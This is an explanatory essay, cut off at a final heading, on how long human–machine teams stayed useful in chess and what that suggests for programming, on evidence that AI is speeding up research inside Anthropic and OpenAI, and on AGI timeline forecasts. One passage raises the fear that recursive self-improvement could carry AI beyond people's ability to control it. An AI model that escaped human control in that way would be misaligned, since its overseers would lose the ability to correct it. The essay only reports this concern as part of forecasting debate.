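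By 2017 the teams' lead over engines was too small to detect. In the running commentary *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a competitor writing as Ozymandias calculated everyone's performance after 20 rounds of that year's biggest event, correcting for mouse slips and lost connections. Among those who had played nearly every game in the same mode, two engines rated highest, at 2600 and 2594, followed by three teams between 2587 and 2589. Gaps this small are not meaningful over 20 games. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought a team played slightly better than an engine, but called the difference in performance "negligible".

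ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* disagreed, arguing after DeepMind's AlphaZero had beaten the top conventional engine that the strongest player in the world was still a human–machine team, because the team had opening discoveries that no engine contained. The tournaments can't refute this, because the "lone" engines also used openings their owners had prepared. The tournaments do show that human help during the game had stopped making a measurable difference.

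### What the person added

When engines disagreed, a person could choose between them. This choice mattered less between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka dominated the other engines, and more once several engines were close in strength. In 2014, many entrants used Stockfish for its depth of calculation, Houdini for its balance and Komodo for endgames. Choosing became useful again when engines began to work on quite different principles, but by then a program could do it, as Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains.

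People also steered games towards positions that engines misjudged. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, describes one of his older games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). Engines recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that the defender could hold by blocking the position. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to see. Neural-network engines have since made such discoveries much rarer. Thomas Zipproth, who builds opening books by computer, wrote in the 2017 discussion that he could now solve almost any problem position by calculation. The main exceptions were very closed positions, fortresses and some endgames.

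People also helped by choosing which moves the engines should analyse for longer. In one game in 2014, Black had a winning queen check that several engines rated as a draw. The player trusted them, chose another move and drew. When Nickel tested the position later, Houdini took 80 minutes to prefer the check and Stockfish took three. If a person suspected the check was good and played out the next few moves, Stockfish needed about a minute to rate it as winning. A good hunch could therefore save more than an hour with Houdini but only about two minutes with Stockfish. The team also lost time because the person had to enter moves by hand, while an engine playing alone could reply at once to a move it had expected.

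None of this required the person to be good at chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players across ordinary, team and engine tournaments. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In the other formats this advantage almost vanished. Some people still did consistently better than others because they were better at choosing, tuning and managing engines. That skill was unrelated or even negatively related to their skill at chess. The players' average rating was about 1,800, and their engines' was 3,155. At that gap, a person playing alone could expect to score about one point in 2,400 games against the engine.

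### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about a move and may use engines, so anything people can still add should show in their games. Edwards won his title with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* notes that one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) says that about 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn, and describes a trial of a scoring system that gives unequal points for some draws.

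| Games | Share drawn |
|---|---|
| Krakowski and colleagues' players without engines, 2000–2017 | 39% |
| Freestyle tournament, 2014 | 67% |
| Freestyle tournament, 2017 | 89% |
| Correspondence world final, 2020–2022 | 88% (97% without the player who lost 13 games) |
| Many correspondence tournaments, 2025 | about 98% |

Edwards thinks the main remaining hope for people is slow manoeuvring when the pawns are locked. In the world final he worked out a four-step plan of this kind, and he needed 37 moves to lure one of his opponent's pawns forward. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried something else, but the game still ended in a draw.

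Draws make it hard to say when people stopped being useful in human–machine chess teams. Perfect play from both sides probably leads to a draw, so once engines almost never lose, even a team that understands the game better can't show it in its results.

### How long the lead lasted

My best guess is that human–machine teams stayed ahead for about ten years after 2005, when engines were clearly overtaking the best humans, but the evidence from 2008 to 2014 is too thin to be confident. If the teams' lead in 2014 was real and had gone by 2017, it lasted 9 to 12 years after 2005. If the 2014 result was luck, the lead could have ended as early as 2008, after only three years. Counting from Deep Blue's win in 1997 to the tournament of 2017 would give 20 years, but 2005 is a better starting point for a comparison with programming because strong players without help were about as good as engines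 for much of the earlier period.

The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted by avturchin (2018) in *Gwern about centaurs*, says human–machine teams led in chess for "barely a decade", and that their lead would have been shorter if anyone had researched computer chess seriously after Deep Blue. For Go, he puts the lead at a year at most. Far more money goes into coding agents than went into chess engines, so ten years is a poor forecast for programming even if the same sequence of events repeats.

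### Teams in other kinds of work

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

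| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Teams usually beat unaided people, but where AI was the stronger partner, adding a person made the results worse. The person had the final say in over 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

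Some arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose AI is right in a share a of cases, and the person corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability w. The team is then right in a share

a + (1 − a)c − aw

and it beats AI alone only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a). If AI is right 73% of the time, the person must be 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If AI is right 99% of the time, the person must be 99 times as likely.

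One of the experiments used an AI system that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people working with the AI scored 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, so they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

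Chess teams did better than this pattern suggests, since they kept their lead after engines had become much stronger than people. This was probably because players could check a hunch with the engine before acting on it, which kept w low. Programmers can often check their hunches too, by running the tests.

Most of the experiments involved choosing from a fixed set of options, which isn't much like programming. When the task was to create something, such as text or images, teams did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (g = +0.19). That gain wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance, as programmers often do with agents. The experiments also predate today's coding agents. The analysts who used Claude Code usually accepted its choice of method,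 so a person's final say may matter less than it appears to.

### Where programming differs from chess

Edwards considers correspondence chess an early warning and expects most professions to be under stress within a decade. A commenter replying to avturchin objected that games with limited options and complete information can't be generalised to everything people do. Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had freely generalised from chess when it favoured human–machine teams. Gwern's complaint about them is fair, but it doesn't justify generalising from chess, whether the results favour those teams or machines alone.

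The strongest reason to expect a longer human role in programming than in chess is that the results of software design choices can take years to appear. A chess engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from who won, but nobody can run a payroll system for five years a million times to find out which design is easiest to maintain. AI should therefore improve more slowly at judging such designs than it did at chess. But people also learn slowly from such rare feedback, so they may not be hard to overtake.

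Contested goals also give people an advantage over AI. The rules of chess define winning, but a sales department and a legal department may want different things from the same program. Someone has to settle the disagreement, and a person in the company may have the authority to do so and know things that nobody wrote down. The advantage in knowledge lasts only until AI agents learn the same things, which they can do by interviewing people or reading the company's messages. Authority lasts longer, but it belongs to whoever runs the business, who needn't be a programmer.

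Legal responsibility can keep people involved in programming even when they don't improve the software. Similarly, correspondence chess still has a human world champion, no matter how many of the winning moves an engine found.

Other differences suggest that people will be needed for less time in programming than they were in chess. Chess engines could only play chess, so replacing the person who chose between them took a separate program. The model inside a coding agent can also choose tools, divide up work and review what another agent has done. People can also cause more delay in programming. A chess player had to keep up with one game, but a programmer supervising dozens of agents may hold them all up.

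The programming tasks most like chess are the easily checked ones, such as rebuilding a program from a working copy, porting code that has thorough tests, or making a script run faster. For these tasks, chess seems a reasonable guide to the order in which people stop being useful. In chess, human intervention during the game stopped helping while human preparation of openings still helped, and then programs began to calculate the openings too. Programmers may stop improving an agent's work while it runs but still help by writing the tests beforehand, as Carlini did for his compiler. These tasks still differ from chess because checkmate is never ambiguous, while a program can pass all its tests and still have faults, as the port of Bun did.

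Scoring results quickly isn't enough if each attempt takes a lot of time or compute. Greenblatt's agents could measure their progress on an AI research problem but still struggled to find good ideas. A chess engine can make up for poor ideas by examining millions of positions a second, but an agent that has to train a model to test each idea can't. A person who knows which few ideas are worth trying may therefore stay useful for longer in this kind of research than in chess, even though its results are easy to measure.

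## AI inside the laboratories that build it

AI companies already use agents in this kind of research. Much of the work of improving an AI model is programming, such as writing the code that trains it, building the tasks it practises on and keeping thousands of chips in use. If AI speeds up that work, the next model arrives sooner, and it may speed up the work on its successor even more. AI's progress in programming could therefore bring AGI closer even if AGI requires much more than programming. Fortune (2026) describes the fear that this cycle, known as recursive self-improvement, could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI quickly advances beyond people's ability to control it.

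Faster research doesn't have to lead to runaway progress, because research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, makes research 20% faster. If the work got no harder, ten years' worth would take about five years, and no amount of progress would take more than six. But if each year's worth also takes 20% more work than the one before, the two effects cancel out, and ten years' worth takes ten years.

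The share of code that AI writes matters less for AGI timelines than the AI R&D speed-up, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps develop AI. Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess the speed-up from public models and the companies' own claims.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

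According to METR's summary, quoted on the blog thezvi, Anthropic shared information including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, spending on agents, internal surveys, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

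METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI. Most of the team, though not all, came to hold this view. The report also persuaded some outside forecasters to expect AGI sooner.

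### How METR compared the two rates

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated how many points a year Anthropic's best models gained before and after October 2025, then divided the later rate by the earlier one. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives the invented example of an index whose pace doubles from 15 points a year to 30.

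METR put the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure depends partly on models the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae.

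Other reasonable choices give quite different answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | 1.7 |
| The same comparison, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Full range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |

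Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In Thomas's example, if the index's normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, a later pace of 30 would be faster by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.

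The index also consists of tasks that a computer can easily score, the kind agents do best. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to less clearly specified work. It adds that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world impact, which would make 1.9 too low.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR had to infer the cause because it couldn't run an experiment in which half of Anthropic gave up AI for a year. It first checked whether compute could explain the acceleration, and it is confident that growth in training compute had not sped up. Interviews and surveys about how staff used AI were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. The 80% figure is a judgment based on all this evidence and was not calculated.

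If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped up AI R&D by a factor of 1.8. If the pace has risen by only 30% and AI accounts for half of that, the factor is 1.15. METR considers both possible. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to thezvi.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation after the report came out, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Perhaps Anthropic benefited, a year later than OpenAI, from using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. When companies began using this technique in 2024, progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed, but only OpenAI's models accelerated, and they then took the lead. Anthropic's models accelerated similarly in late 2025, and the change shows even in their public scores. Nobody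 attributed the 2024 acceleration to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time.

OpenAI's recent progress fits this explanation fairly well. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so if agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. By its own measurement, OpenAI has progressed only 17% faster since August 2025 than Epoch AI estimates the whole frontier has since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the two rates as 16.4 and 14 points a year.

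METR already accepts part of nostalgebraist's explanation, because it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Its 80% figure is for October 2026. But the public scores rose at a fairly steady rate after the initial jump. AI's contribution could still have grown during that time if the other causes faded at about the same speed, which is possible because a new training technique gives its largest gains early. It could also have grown if research is getting harder and progress would otherwise have slowed down.

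A third explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that this growth appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation, and Anthropic also spends money on staff, data and experiments.

AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research noticeably, but the public evidence doesn't establish that the speed-up is as large as 1.8. METR's staff may have good reasons for that figure that outsiders can't check.

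### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admits that members of the public have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Even with all the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

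Anthropic's behaviour in August suggests that it was not trying to make its progress look fast, although its upcoming sale of shares to the public might have given it a reason to. It announced that month that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

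The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning sign. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Anthropic's own figures

METR's interviewees said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

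Some of Anthropic's own figures look more like automation, although its engineers still direct and review the work. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but notes that nobody has audited these numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

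In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic went further and said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the company used its own models to rate who had led what. Claude could also lead work that people had decided was worth doing, so the 26% doesn't contradict what METR heard, but the increase shows how quickly the division of labour was changing. A year earlier, engineers whom Anthropic surveyed thought they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks, and most of those were tedious (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*).

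The 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff claimed in polls is the hardest of the company's figures to reconcile with a doubling. The claimed gain had doubled within a few months. Staff could be right about the gain on a particular task but overestimate the gain across their whole job. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times as fast only doubles the speed of the whole job. Research also has to wait for experiments, and faster programming doesn't shorten a three-week training run.

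In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that the staff survey was too small and poorly framed, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a clearer question: would the company be just as happy if AI vanished but all its technical staff could work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking? Redwood considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much.

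OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question and got much lower answers. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or alternatively 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents multiply the value of each person's labour by about 1.7. People may be reluctant to say that they would part with more of their colleagues, but that reluctance would have to be very strong to explain the gap between 1.7 and 12. The answer about compute suggests that giving agents to a team without them is worth about as much as giving it 43% more compute (1/0.7 = 1.43).

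### How long a task OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about what agents do on real research tasks. In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged the results. The Rundown AI noted that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in, and that the success rates left out every task whose outcome was uncertain.

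The November update revised the method and estimated how often agents finished tasks on their own, for two ranges of task length measured in human time. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives rough time horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
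| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon barely moved, and at its rate of growth it would take about 19 months to double. The 80% figures are uncertain because they are far below the range of the data. But the pattern makes sense if agents got much better at long tasks while they kept failing a share of tasks of every length, for example because the instructions were unclear or the agents lacked access to something they needed.

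Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement could come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The rise in success would exaggerate the agents' progress if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and understate it if they gave better agents harder work.

The researchers delegated more work to agents, and the median researcher's daily use, valued at public prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. By then, agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, and over two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The poll didn't include the option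 of an engineer equipped with the latest model.

### Naam's argument against the time-horizon charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that data like OpenAI's discredit the forecasts people make from METR's chart. He starts with METR's 80% horizons, which reached 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, and extends them to newer models using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. He compares the result with his own 80% horizons for real work, which are 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The Google figure comes from a chart the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

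The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is over 100-fold for *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI quickly automates its own development. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening.

The people Naam criticises had expected some of this. METR knew that experts might be up to ten times as fast as the programmers it timed. The scenario also warned that real tasks could be much harder than benchmark tasks of the same length. Naam acknowledges both points but replies that the gaps are larger than tenfold. Allowing for experts' speed would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

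Naam's choice of the 80% level makes the gap look wider. At that level, the horizon of OpenAI's agents is a fifteenth of Mythos Preview's. If the rough curve above is right, their 50% horizon is over two hours, about a seventh of the 16 hours METR gave for Mythos Preview. The 50% gap could be wider than that, because METR's figure is a lower bound.

The gap's effect on AGI dates depends on whether it is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Agents will close it in about two years if horizons on real tasks double every five months, as OpenAI's 50% horizon seems to have done, or in about eight years if they double every 19 months. We can't tell which pace will continue from seven months of data on a changing mix of tasks at one company. The slower pace matters more for replacing a programmer outright, because an employer needs work that is nearly always right.

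Short horizons don't rule out a large AI R&D speed-up. A researcher who runs four agents and keeps only the work that succeeds can get a lot done even if each agent is unreliable, as long as failures are easy to spot. At OpenAI, failures are often hard to spot. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

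Naam reasonably complains that Anthropic publishes much less than OpenAI. METR's doubling and OpenAI's short horizons come from different companies and measure different things, so nobody can compare them properly until one company releases both.

### Engineering and research judgment

If agents only carry out researchers' ideas faster, those ideas and the time experiments take will limit the speed-up. Much of the limit set by researchers' ideas goes away if agents also learn to choose which ideas to pursue.

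Kirgis and colleagues tested both abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

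The result rests on only two cases, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. A useful comparison would be how often they would reject a good doctoral student's attempt. Still, the result agrees with METR's findings when models designed evaluations and with Greenblatt's experience of agents that mistook bad results for good ones.

OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account of their own models. Those who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra said that people came up with every core idea and AI helped carry them out. Those who worked on later training and safety monitoring gave people all the credit for both Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely before scaling it up.

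OpenAI's success rates divide less neatly between engineering and judgment. Agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions and 58% of analytical tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Their success rate was 29% for creating environments to train and test models, and lower still for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the hardest work for agents is therefore ordinary but difficult software engineering inside a large existing system, which LoLBench's agents also struggled with. Answering a question about a result may take judgment, but it is a small task that leaves no code to maintain.

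Better engineering can also make up for some lack of judgment, because a team that can test an idea in a day instead of a week can try more bad ones. This works for small experiments but not for a training run that occupies much of a company's compute, so someone still has to decide which few ideas to test at that scale. According to McCandlish, METR has concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

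People's lead over AI in coming up with ideas may already be narrowing. The pre-training researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had only worked well after Codex suggested a change. A researcher on the same team thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last. These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to say who had an idea first in a long conversation. But the same group had credited AI with no core ideas for the model released eleven weeks earlier.

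## Forecasts that reason from automated coding to early AGI

Forecasters with very early dates for AGI mostly don't expect today's agents to improve at law, medicine and everything else until they match people. They expect AI to take over programming at an AI company first, then the research, and then to build the systems that can do the rest. The argument has five steps:

1. Agents complete longer and longer programming tasks.
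2. The tasks become long enough for agents to take over an AI company's coding.
3. Agents learn to choose experiments and interpret the results, so they take over the research too.
4. AI progress speeds up several-fold.
5. The resulting systems outperform top human experts at nearly all cognitive work.

The best-known version is *AI 2027*, the scenario that Naam criticises. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. Even then, the scenario was faster than the group expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028, and other team members had later dates.

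### Where the data run out

The growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete is well measured, at least for tidy tasks. Forecasters have to guess how long those tasks must be before agents can take over an AI company's coding, because that hasn't happened yet.

Taking over research requires more than programming. In his spring essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considered which parts of AI research an agent could do if it excelled only at easily checked tasks. It could write fast versions of precisely specified experiments and build internal tools. It would help less with training environments, whose quality is hard to judge, or with full-scale training runs, where every check is expensive. He expected companies to soon hit some other limit. But he noted that much progress comes from fairly unoriginal research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could still speed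 it up a lot.

The evidence on research judgment conflicts. Greenblatt thought that agents' judgment was improving much more slowly than their other skills, perhaps because it comes mainly from pre-training, which he estimated was progressing at a third to a half of the overall pace. But NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that AI's "experimental research taste" on a newer benchmark, TasteVal, has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, and that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at a thirtieth of the cost. TasteVal has only eight tasks and 24 human experts, or three per task on average. It also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, for which OpenAI's researchers still gave people most of the credit.

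METR's study of Anthropic is the main evidence for the claim that progress speeds up, and its figure for AI's share of the speed-up is a judgment. Making researchers more productive also doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Suppose progress depends equally on labour and computing power, so that its pace is the square root of their product. With the same computing power, making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would raise the pace by only 30%. Researchers would have to be 2.9 times as productive to raise it 1.7 times.

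There is almost no data on how quickly AI that is better than people at AI research would produce AI that is better than people at everything else. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes a series of milestones that starts with a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher, and it says that forecasting how quickly AI will pass them requires intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was about two.

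### How long until AI can do a year's work?

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time needed to get from a horizon h to a longer horizon H is

T = D × log₂(H / h)

where D is the doubling time. Suppose the best agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and need one of 2,000 hours, a working year. That is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. It takes 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, about the pace of 2025, and 40 months if each takes 7, close to the slower long-run trend.

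The answer depends as much on the two horizons as on the doubling time:

| Horizon now | Horizon needed | Doublings | Months at 3.6 each | Months at 7 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 40 hours | 6,000 hours (three years' work) | 7.2 | 26 | 51 |
| 40 hours | 80 hours (if agents can split up longer jobs) | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 800 hours (easily checked tasks) | 2,000 hours | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
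| 13 hours (ordinary tasks at AI companies) | 2,000 hours | 7.2 | 26 | 51 |
| 4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success) | 2,000 hours | 9.0 | 32 | 63 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's research tasks at 80% success) | 2,000 hours | 12.9 | 46 | 90 |

The rows for easily checked and ordinary tasks use Greenblatt's estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on easily checked tasks as on METR's suite, and as little as a third as long on ordinary tasks. The last row uses Naam's figure. OpenAI's own 80% results imply one doubling every 19 months, and at that pace the same 12.9 doublings would take 20 years. That pace is uncertain, but a forecaster who cares about reliable work on real tasks also has little reason to be confident of 20 months.

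The 80-hour row comes from Ajeya Cotra's argument in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). You can't sensibly divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years of work nearly always consists of smaller jobs that a team does in parallel. If long projects could be completely divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces.

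Cotra doubts that splitting up long projects will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Agents also did much worse on the maintenance benchmarks when they had to build on their own earlier changes, which is another reason for doubt. On the other hand, agents are cheap and persistent enough to keep far better records than human teams do.

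### Why one assumption can move the date by 21 years

The AI Futures Project builds a full model from this kind of extrapolation. Its milestone for programming is the automated coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone compares AI working alone with programmers working without AI, so reaching it wouldn't show that AI alone had caught up with programmers who use AI.

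The original model, from December 2025, used METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. It calculated how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) the coder would need, then simulated how fast the company would reach that amount. It then simulated how AI would automate research judgment and how progress would accelerate as a result.

The model also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. Greenblatt's argument about agents that notice and repair their own errors is one reason to expect this. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the 5.6 doublings from a week to a year take 16 months instead of 20. The horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, because the doubling times add up to 3.6 / 0.1 = 36. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, reaching a year-long horizon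 takes 26 months and the horizon never becomes infinite.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model for depending so heavily on this one assumption, which could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and doesn't use time horizons in this way. METR published it in February, well before its study of Anthropic.

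The AI Futures Project largely accepted the criticism. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the weaknesses of the horizon method "huge" and admitted that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other methods, and their favourite uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes an AI company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

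T = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the current uplift and U is the uplift at which an automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for the doubling time. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The starting value is uncertain. METR's second productivity trial suggested an uplift as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower bound because the trial left out some tasks and people. Starting there would delay the automated coder to spring 2030. The average in Anthropic's staff survey was 4, which would bring it forward to September 2027. The doubling time is also partly a judgment. Surveyed uplift at Anthropic had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo chose a longer one because the latest model was above trend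 and he gave weight to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

The other new method extrapolates revenue. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives an early version where leading AI companies' revenue starts at about $20 billion a year and grows 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Revenue is a helpful measure because customers pay for work they find useful, but nobody knows how much an automated coder would bring in. In August all three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the assumptions for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

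### A year of changing medians

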